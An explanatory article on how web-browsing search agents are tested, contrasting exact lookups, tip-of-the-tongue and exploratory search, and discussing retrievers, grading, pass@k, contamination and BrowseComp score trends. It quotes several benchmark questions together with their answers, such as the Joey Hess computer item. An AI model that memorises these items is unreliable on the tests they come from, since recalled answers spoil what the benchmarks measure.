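# Vague and Exact Search Requests as Tests of Web-Browsing Agents

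## How browsing agents search and how they are tested

A browsing agent, or search agent, is a language model that answers a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. Researchers test these agents on sets of questions with known answers and report the share each one gets right. Some questions are exact lookups, which name their subject, so one or two obvious queries find the answer. Others describe the subject only through several indirect clues, as in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025.

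People often call the clue-based questions vague, but the word can mean three different things. A question may describe a definite target without naming it, a request may have no single right answer, or a request may leave out something only the user knows, such as their budget or taste. Most tests described as vague or exploratory search contain questions with a definite target.

### One run, step by step

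*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) includes an abridged log of its agent working on a BrowseComp question. The agent has to identify the first computer that a software developer bought jointly with their father in the 1980s. The developer claimed to have built a solar-powered fridge, lived a rustic life "in a hole in the map", had memories of a developers' conference in Edinburgh and enjoyed caving.

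The model first writes out some reasoning, concluding that it should look for pages that combine several of these traits. It then issues queries such as "software developer solar-powered fridge rustic lifestyle". The search tool passes them to Google and returns up to ten results per query, each with a title, a short snippet and a link. The top results are useless, including a paper on a fridge with a Bluetooth module and a job advertisement from an energy company. A second round of queries, about caving and Edinburgh, brings up a calendar of developer conferences. In the third round, the model combines the fridge with the odd phrase "hole in the map", which it had paired with caving in the first round. The results include a telescope manual and an interview on the site LWN.net, which the model opens. When the model opens a page, another language model reads the full text and returns a summary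 fitted to a stated goal.

The model finds the name Joey Hess in the interview, and its queries change to searches about him. "Joey Hess solar-powered fridge" returns two articles about the fridge as the top results. A query about Edinburgh leads to an interview about conferences of Debian, a free operating system. "Joey Hess caving" mostly returns results about other people called Joe Hess, and nothing in the printed log shows whether the caving clue fits him. The model continues anyway, opens a post on Hess's blog and correctly answers that the computer was an Atari 130XE. The run takes ten steps, including six searches and three page visits.

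Most browsing agents follow a loop of reasoning, action and observation called ReAct. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write it as (τₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | hₜ). At step t, the model π produces reasoning τₜ and an action aₜ, given the history hₜ, which contains the question and all previous steps. The action is a search, a page visit or a final answer. The agent adds whatever a tool returns to the history and begins the next step.

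Because the history only grows, long runs can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Liu and Zhu ran six agents on the same questions with the same tools and found that search snippets, rather than opened pages, took up 66–85% of that space. One of the six, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because it ran out of space. The median run used 14 to 33 searches, depending on the agent, and opened only one to three pages. Experimenters also set limits. Liu and Zhu stopped a run after 128 turns or 150 minutes, while Li and colleagues allowed 30 tool calls.

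In a newer variant of the search loop, which uses the software library *OpenSaC* (2026), the model writes small programs that group several searches and merge and filter the results. This way, not every intermediate result has to pass through the model.

### How a search engine ranks pages

The retriever is the part of a search engine that picks documents for a query. *AgentIR* (2026) points out that the retriever normally receives only the query, not the agent's reasoning. The search results therefore depend heavily on the words of the query and on how the retriever compares them with a document.

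A lexical retriever ranks documents by the words they share with the query. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) includes the query "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25, the standard lexical method, gives each query word a weight of roughly log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, if 200,000 contain "born" and five contain "Furset", the weights are about 1.4 and 12.1. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains, with a correction for length and some credit for repeated words that levels off quickly. The five documents containing "Furset" therefore rank at the top almost regardless of what else they say, and they are few enough to read quickly.

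A dense retriever compares texts using lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which one neural network turns every passage into a list of 768 numbers ahead of time, and a second network does the same to the query when it arrives. The retriever multiplies the query's list with each passage's list, number by number, adds up the products and returns the passages with the highest totals. Training adjusts the two networks so that a question scores high with a passage that answers it and low with other passages.

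One example is the query "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which describes a character without naming him. A passage that answers it calls Sauron "the villain" and contains neither "bad" nor "guy". BM25 can match the story's title, but the title also appears in other passages about the trilogy. A dense retriever can match "bad guy" to "villain" and find the right passage.

Early dense retrievers handled rare names badly. Sciavolino and colleagues tested birthplace questions like the one about Furset and found that BM25 put a passage with the answer among its top twenty results 75.3% of the time, against 25.4% for a dense retriever, which did well only on famous names. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) closed the gap within months by adding a second dense retriever trained to imitate word matching. Lexical retrievers still work very well when the query is a rare name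 and poorly when it is a description. Commercial search engines probably mix several methods, though their owners do not publish the details.

### Scoring the answers

Browsing tests mostly use questions whose answers are a name, a date or a number. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp's questions as hard to solve but with short answers that are easy to verify. The test set includes a reference answer for each question, and a separate language model, the grader, checks whether the agent's answer matches it.

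Liu and Zhu graded answers with GPT-4o, *G-ReAct* (2026) used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and *BrowseMaster* (2025) used a specialised model called xVerify-9B. The choice of grader should matter only a little when answers are this short. For three of their agents, Liu and Zhu found that 18–20% of the wrong answers were close to the reference in spelling, and they attributed these to formatting differences such as extra words, stray markup and capital letters. They are probably right about many of them, but a factually wrong answer can also be spelled much like the correct one, as when an agent answers "1987" instead of "1986".

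A single run is a noisy measurement, because the model's output is partly random and the agent may take a different route each time. Evaluators therefore usually run each question several times and average the results. This average is called pass@1, the chance that one try is right. Pass@k, which comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is the chance that at least one of k tries is right. The paper estimates it from n tries, c of them correct, as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. An agent that is right in 2 of 10 tries has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@3 of 53%. The formula assumes that the tries are independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so it does not hold for an agent that carries notes from one try to the next.

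Pass@k is useful for programs because a user can run tests and keep the program that passes. Someone with a search question has no such tests. If three runs return three different names, a good pass@3 means that the right one is probably among them, but the user still has to work out which it is. The gap between the two figures does indicate how consistent an agent is, and Li and colleagues found it especially wide on BrowseComp before the last stage of their training.

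Long runs cost money, so many published scores come from only a sample of the questions. *BrowseMaster* used 200 questions from BrowseComp because of limits on its search service. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* used 60 for its final test, so each question is worth 1.7 points. *G-ReAct* takes most of its rivals' scores from technical reports and leaderboards. This is common practice, and it means that scores in the same table may come from different graders and search engines.

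### Taking the search tools away

A language model is trained on a large part of the web, so it may be able to answer a test question from its training data without searching. Closed-book accuracy measures this as the share of questions a model answers correctly without any search tools.

Li and colleagues found that most 2025 models had closed-book accuracy close to zero on the English BrowseComp questions, with a high of 6.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini. On the Chinese counterpart of the test, however, DeepSeek-R1 answered 26.3% of the questions without tools, slightly more than the 25.5% that Li and colleagues' own mid-sized agent answered with a search engine. A browsing score of 25% on the Chinese test is therefore not enough evidence that an agent found anything by searching.

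Closed-book accuracy probably understates how much memory helps. A model that cannot settle on one answer from memory may still include the right one among several guesses, then check it with the search engine. In its subtitle, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the question of whether search agents are "Just Verifying What They Already Know".

### Live web and fixed corpus

Some tests have the agent search the live web through a commercial search engine. People use these systems this way, but it makes for poor experiments because both the pages and the engine change, and nobody outside the search company can say why a document ranked where it did. Test questions also circulate online, sometimes with their answers, so an agent that searches for the words of a question may find the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the answers to nearly a quarter of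 the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical question set, are exposed on the web. It recommends private test sets, sealed environments and open logs of what each agent searched for and read.

Browsing agents can also be tested on a fixed corpus, a set of documents that stays the same for every agent. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for BrowseComp. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and marking those that contained the answer. To make the search hard, the team split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. Experimenters can change the retriever while keeping everything else the same, or check whether an agent ever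 retrieved a page containing the answer.

A frozen collection also has drawbacks. More than 400 of the original questions were dropped, mostly because o3 or the students could not assemble the evidence, so the remaining questions may be easier. The collection's 100,000 documents are also a tiny fraction of the web. Chen and colleagues found the same ranking of retrievers when they enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents, but they tested only two agents, neither of which answered much more than 10% of the questions correctly. Liu and Zhu offer a rough comparison using a stronger agent, GLM 5.1, the best they tested. It averaged 20 searches a question on the frozen collection and scored 74.1%. On 200 BrowseComp questions with the live web, it needed about 65 tool calls a question and scored 64.0%. The gap is only suggestive because the two sets of questions differed.

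### What goes into a score

An agent's score on such a test depends on its memory, search engine and budget as well as its skill at searching. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 55.9% to 70.1% by replacing BM25 with a modern dense retriever. When they switched one of OpenAI's small open models from low to high effort, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. High effort also means longer reasoning, so the gain cannot be attributed to the extra searches alone. More searching is not a sign of a better agent, however, since the one that searched most among Liu and Zhu's six agents had the lowest score.

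Skill and memory are the hardest pair to separate. Liu and Zhu looked at 366 questions on which some agents had retrieved a page with the answer and others had not. The agents that had the page were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. This rules out the possibility that the agents were simply reciting answers from memory. But Liu and Zhu acknowledge that memory may still have helped them search. All six agents used the same retriever, so the successful ones must have written better queries, and they may have done so because they already had some idea of what to look for.

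How much each ingredient matters depends on how the question is phrased. If it asks what Joey Hess's first computer was, his name is already a good query. Skill and budget then matter little, and an agent that fails has probably used a search engine that does not list the blog. If the question instead identifies him by the fridge and the hole in the map, the agent has to get through several rounds of bad results before it has a name to search for. Unless the model can guess from the fridge alone that the developer is Joey Hess, the agent needs a budget for those rounds, a retriever that can handle descriptions, and some sense of which clue to try next.

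## Known-item, tip-of-the-tongue and exploratory search

Librarians helped people who could not name what they wanted long before browsing agents existed, and benchmark designers have borrowed much of the librarians' vocabulary. Tip-of-the-tongue search combines features of known-item search and exploratory search, which writers often present as opposites. The searcher wants one particular thing but has to explore to find it.

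### Known-item search

In 1876 the American librarian Charles Cutter listed the purposes of a library catalogue, the first of which was to let people find a book whose author, title or subject they knew (quoted in Hjørland, 2025, *Known Item Search*). Later librarians mostly left out subject and used "known-item search" to mean looking up a particular book by its author or title. They contrasted it with subject search, in which someone wants material on a topic without having a particular book in mind.

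The term has widened since then. The item can now be a web page or a song, and the searcher can start from any sort of clue. ISO 5127, an international standard for library terms, requires only that the searcher has a specific item in mind from the start. Lee, Renear and Smith (2006), in *Known-Item Search*, surveyed the definitions and found hardly any feature that they could confidently call essential. The item does not even have to exist. Hjørland once looked for an article in the journal *Kybernetes* that ChatGPT had cited, and this was a known-item search even though the article was not on the cited pages.

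Known-item searches are usually easy when the searcher has a name to go on. A surname and a few words of the title are normally enough, and Hjørland cites a study of library catalogues in which 88% of known-item searchers succeeded. The information scientist Michael Buckland has suggested that people refer to the target in a known-item search and describe it in other searches. Hjørland doubts that this distinction holds. A scholar tracing a half-remembered quotation wants one particular document but often has only general terms to search with. This seems right, and it means that a searcher can have a definite target without being able to name it.

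### People who cannot say what they want

For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor interviewed librarians in the 1960s about how they work out what a visitor needs. Taylor describes a need as beginning with a vague dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words. It becomes a rambling description, then a clear question, and finally a request phrased to suit what the library can deliver, which Taylor calls the "compromised" need.

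Librarians often hear only the compromised version, and it can mislead them. One visitor asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week*, and the request grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to verify that a certain place existed, and this turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Both requests were exact, but a search engine that answered them literally would have given correct results that didn't help the visitors much.

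Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argue that people search because they notice an "anomalous state of knowledge": they don't know enough to deal with a problem, and they generally cannot specify what would fix that. Retrieval systems nonetheless look for the document that best matches the query. Belkin and colleagues object that this assumes users can say exactly what they need, and that a description of what someone does not know will resemble a document by someone who does. They judged intuitively, without a retrieval test, that best-match retrieval suited only two of the 35 people in their study.

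Modern dense retrievers have resolved part of this objection, since they can match a question to a passage that is worded very differently, but the user still has to come up with a question that has an answer.

### Exploratory search

*Supporting Exploratory Search* (White, Kules and colleagues, 2006) introduces exploratory search with the example of someone who wants to find classical music they might enjoy but does not know what Beethoven or Berlioz sounds like. People in this position have very little to type into a search box. They usually try a tentative query and use the results to decide what to do next.

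Information scientists, notably Gary Marchionini, distinguished exploratory search from lookup, which returns a fact or a particular document. Exploratory search includes learning, in which the searcher reads and compares many results to understand a topic, and investigation, which can take a very long time and may involve looking for gaps in existing knowledge. A person doing a lookup wants one precise result, whereas an investigator would rather read some irrelevant documents than miss a relevant one.

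The Noisy Channel, a blog by the search specialist Daniel Tunkelang, quotes a definition by Marchionini and two colleagues that gives "exploratory" two senses. It can describe a problem that is open-ended and has many sides, or a way of searching in which people follow up whatever they find, revise their queries and switch tactics. The two often go together, but someone who has lost their keys has a definite goal and may still search for them in a very exploratory way.

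Tunkelang thinks the second sense covers almost everything we call search, so he finds it easier to define the exceptions. He calls a search non-exploratory if you know exactly what you want, know exactly how to ask for it, and expect either to get it or to learn that it is unavailable. By this test, the BrowseComp question about Joey Hess's first computer is exploratory, because the agent did not know how to ask for Hess.

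### What people remember about a film

Psychologists use "tip of the tongue" for the state of not quite being able to recall a familiar word. In *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) apply the term to searches for something the searcher has come across before but cannot recall a reliable identifier for. They studied the website I Remember This Movie, where people describe a film and others try to name it. They split 1,000 solved requests into 8,030 sentences and labelled each by the kind of information it contained.

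People mostly remembered things they had seen. About 37% of the sentences described a scene, 27% an object and 18% a type of location, such as a castle. Only 1.2% mentioned a real person connected with the film. Around a tenth described the circumstances of watching it, such as in a film class or as a child whose parents turned it off. People also listed failed searches and made comparisons, such as describing a detective as "kinda like Kevin Bacon". They expressed some doubt in 35% of the sentences.

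Arguello and colleagues then used 339 of the requests, in full, as BM25 queries on a collection of plot descriptions from Wikipedia. The right film appeared in the top ten for 45 of them (13.3%), and for nearly half it was not in the top thousand. When they deleted the sentences about the film itself, the success rate fell to 3.8%. Deleting the sentences that expressed doubt also made the results slightly worse, although the researchers had expected those sentences to do harm. A person can be unsure of the year and still be right that the boy in the film played "electronic music". The difference was only about eight requests out of 300, which is weak evidence that doubtful clues help, but it suggests that an agent should not ignore them.

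The sample overrepresents hard cases because people often turn to such a site after failing to find something with a search engine. But it leaves out the hardest ones because Arguello and colleagues kept only requests with a confirmed answer.

Some of what people remember is wrong. An earlier study that Arguello and colleagues cite found false memories, such as the wrong actor, in 240 of 2,755 questions on Yahoo! Answers. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks the actor was Tom Hanks when it was Bill Paxton. Such errors are particularly harmful with a lexical retriever, which gives surnames so much weight that a wrong name can easily do more damage than no name.

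### The TREC track

Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026) report on a test of this kind of search in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations, organised by the US standards agency NIST, in which research groups run their systems on the same queries and documents. For each of 622 queries, the systems had to rank up to 1,000 articles from 6.4 million Wikipedia pages, placing the one correct article as near the top as possible.

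The queries came from three sources. The organisers took 172 from I Remember This Movie. For another 150, they showed NIST staff pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films. Staff who recognised a picture but could not recall the name wrote a description, then checked the Wikipedia page to confirm they had the right thing in mind. Language models wrote the remaining 300 from summaries of Wikipedia pages. Their instructions were to leave out the name, sound like someone with a vague memory and, optionally, include one or two wrong details.

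One of the staff described an actor who had been in commercials "for casinos maybe" and was one of two men on a talk show with several women, but probably not the talk show with Whoopi Goldberg. The answer was Jerry O'Connell. A user of the movie site remembered an "unknown charlie chaplin sort of movie" in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. The film was Laurel and Hardy's *Another Fine Mess*. The most distinctive name in each query is that of someone not involved in the answer, so a search that matched words would favor results about the wrong person.

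The official score is NDCG@1000. When a query has a single correct article and a system ranks it at position r, the score is 1 / log₂(r + 1), or zero if the article is not in the top thousand. First place is worth 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The best system averaged 0.68 over all the queries, compared with 0.17 for the better of two BM25 baselines and 0.05 for a dense baseline. Its list included the right article for 91% of the queries, compared with 49% for BM25.

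Systems can evidently do far better than BM25 on such descriptions, but the size of the gain is uncertain because only 11 of the 32 submitted runs came with an assurance that the test data had not been used in training, and the movie requests had been public for years. The artificial queries were also somewhat easier than the real movie requests, though they are still useful for comparing systems. *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ranked 40 retrieval systems on real movie requests and on artificial ones for the same films. With one of the better prompts, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.7, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones.

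Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had a small language model turn each rambling TREC description into a short keyword query, with instructions not to guess names. This raised NDCG over the top ten results by 34% compared with feeding the original text into the same chain of rankers. Browsing agents routinely do this kind of rewriting, and they can try again after seeing the results.

### Two separate questions

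The contrast between known-item and exploratory search conflates whether there is a single definite target with whether the request names it. In a factual question, the target is the person or thing the answer is about, so in the BrowseComp example it is Joey Hess rather than the computer.

A search request may or may not have a definite target, and it may or may not include a name to search for. All four combinations occur. "Where was Arve Furset born?" has a definite target and names the person. The description of the actor in the casino commercials has a definite target but no name. A library user who wants something to read about Copenhagen can name the city, but many books would do. The person looking for classical music has no particular piece in mind and no composer's name to start from.

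Neither question covers information that only the user has. "Book my usual hotel" has one definite target but does not name it, and an agent cannot find out which hotel the user means by searching the web. It has to ask the user or look at their past bookings.

The wording of a request does not always show what kind of search it is. Someone who skimmed an article titled "Scientists recover proteins from a 24 million-year-old rhino fossil" might later remember only that scientists got proteins out of some ancient material. *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a case of "fuzzy exploratory search". If the person wants to find that article again, it is a tip-of-the-tongue search. But someone who has never seen the article could type the same words and accept any report on ancient proteins, in which case the search has no definite target. The kind of search depends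 on what the searcher would accept, and in a benchmark the marking rules decide that.

Wang and colleagues also apply the label "fuzzy exploratory search" to "I'd like to learn more about SpaceX's rockets". Unlike the search for the rhino article, this request names its subject and, as they acknowledge, has no single correct answer. Someone who hears that an agent is good at fuzzy exploratory search therefore cannot tell which of the two abilities it has.

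A short question can also name its subject and still take a long time to answer. One example is "In how many of Agatha Christie's novels is the murderer a doctor?" It has one correct answer, apart from some argument over who counts as a doctor. Probably no page states the number, so an agent would have to go through the novels one by one and count. The question isn't vague, but it isn't an exact lookup either, because no obvious query finds the answer. An agent that fails at it may still be good at identifying things from descriptions.

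### Where the benchmarks belong

BrowseComp's questions were designed to have definite targets. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started from a fact and added conditions until it was the only answer that fitted. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, has 300 verified questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. In 140 of them, the agent has to combine independent clues, and in the other 160 it has to use one finding to reach the next. A question of the second type may name its starting point, but it does not name the thing the answer is about.

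Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, call their benchmark a tip-of-the-tongue test. People averaged 98% on its 573 questions, and the best AI system of early 2025 scored about 56%. Wang and colleagues call their 663 queries exploratory, but they designed each one to match as few web pages as possible, ideally one.

| Test | Result sought | One definite target? | Target named? | Makers' description |
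|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sciavolino and colleagues | Short fact | Yes | Yes | Simple entity questions |
| TREC track, Arguello and colleagues | Wikipedia article | Yes | No | Tip-of-the-tongue |
| Kannappan and colleagues | Half-remembered item | Yes | No | Tip-of-the-tongue |
| BrowseComp | Short fact | Yes | No | Hard-to-find information |
| *K-BrowseComp* | Short fact | Yes | No | Hard-to-find information |
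| Wang and colleagues | Web page | Yes, by design | No | Fuzzy exploratory search |

Most of these tests are therefore tip-of-the-tongue searches, even if their makers classify them differently. BrowseComp and Wang and colleagues' test both have a hidden target, and a grader can check whether the agent has found it. Wang and colleagues count BrowseComp as non-exploratory because its answers are single facts, and their own test as exploratory because the agent has to return a whole page, but this is only a difference in what the agent returns.

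BrowseComp questions differ from real tip-of-the-tongue searches because nobody is trying to remember anything. Their clues leave out names but are meant to be true and to single out one answer, so an agent can safely reject any candidate that clearly fails a clue. If it did the same with real recollections, it would sometimes reject the right film because the user had misremembered the actor. Real searchers also tend to recognise the film when someone suggests it, while the agent has only the clues to go by.

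### Exploring to find a definite answer

"Exploratory" is a fair word for these benchmarks if it refers to how agents have to search to solve them. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), which introduces a Wikipedia-based version of BrowseComp with 232 questions, notes that finding the evidence can take substantial exploration. The agent that identified Joey Hess also had to search by trial and error.

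In that sense, though, "exploratory" describes an agent's run more than the question. One model may guess from the solar-powered fridge that the developer is Hess and confirm it with a single query, while another needs dozens of searches to find the answer. A benchmark's makers would have to look at what agents did before claiming that it tests exploration. A high score would then be evidence that an agent can revise its queries and follow up leads, but not that it can help someone who has no definite target.

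If "exploratory" refers to an open-ended problem, BrowseComp and the other tests in the table do not qualify. An agent working on a BrowseComp question can stop when it has a candidate that fits every clue. The person looking for classical music has no such stopping point, and may revise their idea of what they like after hearing the first recording. A test of this kind of search would need someone to judge whether the suggestions were useful, probably over several rounds of conversation. The open-ended sense is better for labelling benchmarks, because almost any hard question calls for some exploratory behaviour, but only some requests lack a single right answer.

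## Why exact lookups gave way to masked questions

For years, researchers tested question answering mostly with exact lookups. Newer tests of browsing agents use masked questions, which replace identifying names with indirect descriptions but still have one definite answer. Supporters of the change usually argue that exact lookups have become too easy to tell strong agents apart. They also argue that masking makes questions much harder to answer without making the answers harder to mark, and that it forces agents to plan their searches and keep going when early attempts fail. The claim that exact lookups are too easy is the strongest of these, while those about marking and planning need more qualification.

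### Single facts and chains of facts

Two standard older tests, TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), mostly ask for a single fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls both saturated, meaning that the best models score so high there is little room to show improvement. The paper's replacement, OpenAI's SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). To make the set difficult, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished set correctly from memory.

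SimpleQA is hard because its facts are obscure, and a search engine removes most of that difficulty. To check the data, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions and cite sources. This person got 94.4% right, and about half of the errors came from faults in the dataset. Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the questions were faulty, so even a perfect agent would score only about 97%. When Li and colleagues ran tests on 200 of the questions, almost every agent with search tools did better than the models answering from memory.

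Multi-hop questions were an earlier attempt at harder questions. The agent must use a fact from one page to find the next, as in "Where was the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award born?" HotpotQA (2018) is the best-known set. Li and colleagues say that such questions typically take an agent only one or two rounds of searching, because the next step is always clear. Chen and colleagues add that HotpotQA draws only on Wikipedia, which language models have seen extensively in training.

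Li and colleagues also have the most direct evidence that differences between agents are harder to see on easy questions. They gave o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 the same browsing tools and tested them on BrowseComp and on the training set of an earlier agent, WebDancer, where more than half of the recorded runs needed only two tool calls. On the WebDancer set, o4-mini scored 90.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.4%. On BrowseComp they scored 26.3% and 9.5%, so o4-mini found nearly three times as many answers. The WebDancer questions are not all exact lookups, but if they are too easy to separate these two models, SimpleQA with a search engine would probably not separate them any better.

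Those results are from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Laboratories may no longer consider exact lookups with search worth reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes results for around 40 tests, among them BrowseComp but not SimpleQA. This is only indirect evidence that current agents all score near the top on exact lookups, but they very likely do.

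### Starting from the answer

Most writers of masked questions, including BrowseComp's, start with a fact and work backwards to the clues. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in detail for a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp. The team wrote the questions from scratch because translated ones often sound unnatural or become simple keyword matches.

One question writer started from a type of Chinese painting called Heaps of Brocade and Ash. According to the question, the art form began in the Yuan dynasty and became popular in the late Qing, and a province added it to its heritage list between 2010 and 2015. Legend has it that a famous painter invented it after drinking. The writer could probably find all of this in a page or two about the painting. A searcher who has only the clues must work out which of many art forms they describe, and no catalogue sorts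 art forms by details like the legend of the drinking painter. But once the searcher has a candidate, a single article may be enough to check it.

Zhou and colleagues checked each question's difficulty in several ways. The question's writer tried three combinations of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised the question if the answer appeared on the first page of results for any search. The writer also revised it if GPT-4o and DeepSeek, both with web search, found the answer easily. This produced 480 questions. Other annotators then had ten minutes per question to find the answer with a search engine but no language model. They answered 76, which Zhou and colleagues dropped.

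BrowseComp's makers also filtered out simple questions, as Li and colleagues mention. EvalScope's *BrowseComp*, the documentation for testing software, gives the average prompt length as 811 characters, compared with 53 for the SimpleQA question about the Rosenblatt Award. The agent must return an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence percentage. OpenAI distributes the questions and answers encrypted, presumably to keep them out of search results and training data.

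Comparing an answer with the stored one is easy, but it is much harder to establish that no other answer fits the question. A question writer who starts from the answer and works backwards to the clues may never come across other answers that match them.

To find questions with more than one correct answer, Zhou and colleagues had several of the strongest AI systems answer the 404 that remained. Annotators then checked whether any alternative answers also satisfied every clue. They rejected 115 questions (28%) as ambiguous, which left 289. This check cannot catch a correct alternative that none of the systems gave.

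One of the questions that survived asks for a television drama and gives three clues about its cast. One clue is that the male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala, a national broadcast, "six years later", but the question doesn't specify later than what. Another is about the female lead's current husband, so it could stop being true. SimpleQA's rules forbid answers that change over time and require each question to specify its scope, for example by asking "which city" instead of "where". These rules are much easier to follow in a short question that names its subject.

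Checking a BrowseComp answer properly can also take a while. The students who verified the evidence for Chen and colleagues' fixed corpus spent about 24 minutes per question on average, including some time marking the relevant passages. Even though they had the answers, they could not confirm 175 of the 1,005 questions they received.

This doesn't mean that those questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. The best agents now give the stored answer to more than 90% of BrowseComp's questions. Unless many of those answers come from leaks, at most about a tenth of the questions can have a wrong stored answer or a rival answer that agents consistently prefer. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain the low scores of 2025. It matters more now because flawed questions could account for a large share of the remaining failures.

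### Planning and persistence

Li and colleagues sort questions into three levels by how uncertain the searcher is at the start and how hard that uncertainty is to reduce.

Level 1 questions involve little uncertainty, and the model either knows the answer or can find it with one simple search. Li and colleagues put SimpleQA at this level, including its question about who won the Rosenblatt Award. Level 2 questions start with more uncertainty but have a clear path to the answer. For example, to find out where the award's winner was born, an agent looks up the winner and then the winner's birthplace.

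A Level 3 question has no such path. One example Li and colleagues generated to train their agent begins with an early Christian hymn whose writer died around the middle of the fifth century. The agent has to name a scientific chronology that reconstructs past environmental conditions and ends in the year the writer died. The answer is "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D."

A searcher could list hymn writers of the period and look up when they died, or look for climate records that end at about the right time. Both lists could be long, and it isn't obvious which to try first. The answer also may not be unique, since nothing in the question rules out another chronology that ends in the same year. Li and colleagues admit that some of their questions may have more than one answer, and say the same of BrowseComp.

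BrowseComp questions take more work than the older kind. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made an average of 35 tool calls (median 26) on the BrowseComp questions it got right. *FALCA* (2026), which presents a training method for search agents, describes how agents use these calls to reword queries, combine evidence from different pages, and eliminate candidates that fit only some of the clues.

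Zhao and colleagues nonetheless argue that most such questions need only a few retrieval steps, because human authors tend to pick well-known subjects with obvious connections. This seems inconsistent with their own count of 35 calls. They may mean that a short route to the answer usually exists, even if an agent tries many others before finding it.

Access to a search engine is not enough to do well. On BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% from memory and only 7.6% with web search on. How a system searches and uses the results evidently matters, and planning is a reasonable guess at what makes the difference.

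But an agent can also make up for poor planning with a larger budget. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% on BrowseComp when it works alone and 93.3% when several agents work together. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a score-tracking page, lists a 92.1% result from the Chinese company Moonshot for a model allowed up to 500 steps per question. Working through hundreds of steps shows persistence, but it is weaker evidence of planning, since an agent that chose its queries badly might also reach the answer.

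Another objection is that hard questions may not resemble anything people ask. Someone who wants the name of a tree-ring record, for example, is unlikely to start from the death of a hymn writer. Li and colleagues report that people could not solve their Level 3 questions within two hours and present this as a sign of quality, but it could equally mean that nobody would ask such questions.

An artificial test can still measure a useful skill, and people do sometimes need to identify something from scattered clues. But that skill may not carry over to other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Earlier versions of the two models in the title had scored 87.4% and 91.5% on BrowseComp. Epoch's tasks involve more than search, so the result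 doesn't show that the models search badly, but a model can evidently score high on BrowseComp without being a good researcher.

### How quickly agents caught up

BrowseComp separated agents very well at first. In the comparison Li and colleagues published in mid-2025, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9%, and OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built for long searches, scored 51.5%. Deep Research also had the best initial score on BrowseComp-ZH, 42.9%, while many other systems scored below 10%.

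Zhao and colleagues write that scores on BrowseComp then rose from 30% to over 90% between August 2025 and May 2026. This somewhat exaggerates the best agents' progress, because Deep Research had already passed 50% when the period began. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, another score tracker, lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at 68.9% in 2025. Even measured from 68.9%, agents eliminated most of the remaining errors in about a year.

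By early 2026, Anthropic was reporting 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's figures from September are 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. In October the tracker Steel.dev ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first at 92.2%, apparently with several agents working in parallel. None of these exceeds the 93.3% that Claude Mythos 5 had reached by June with multiple agents, so the scores seem to have levelled off.

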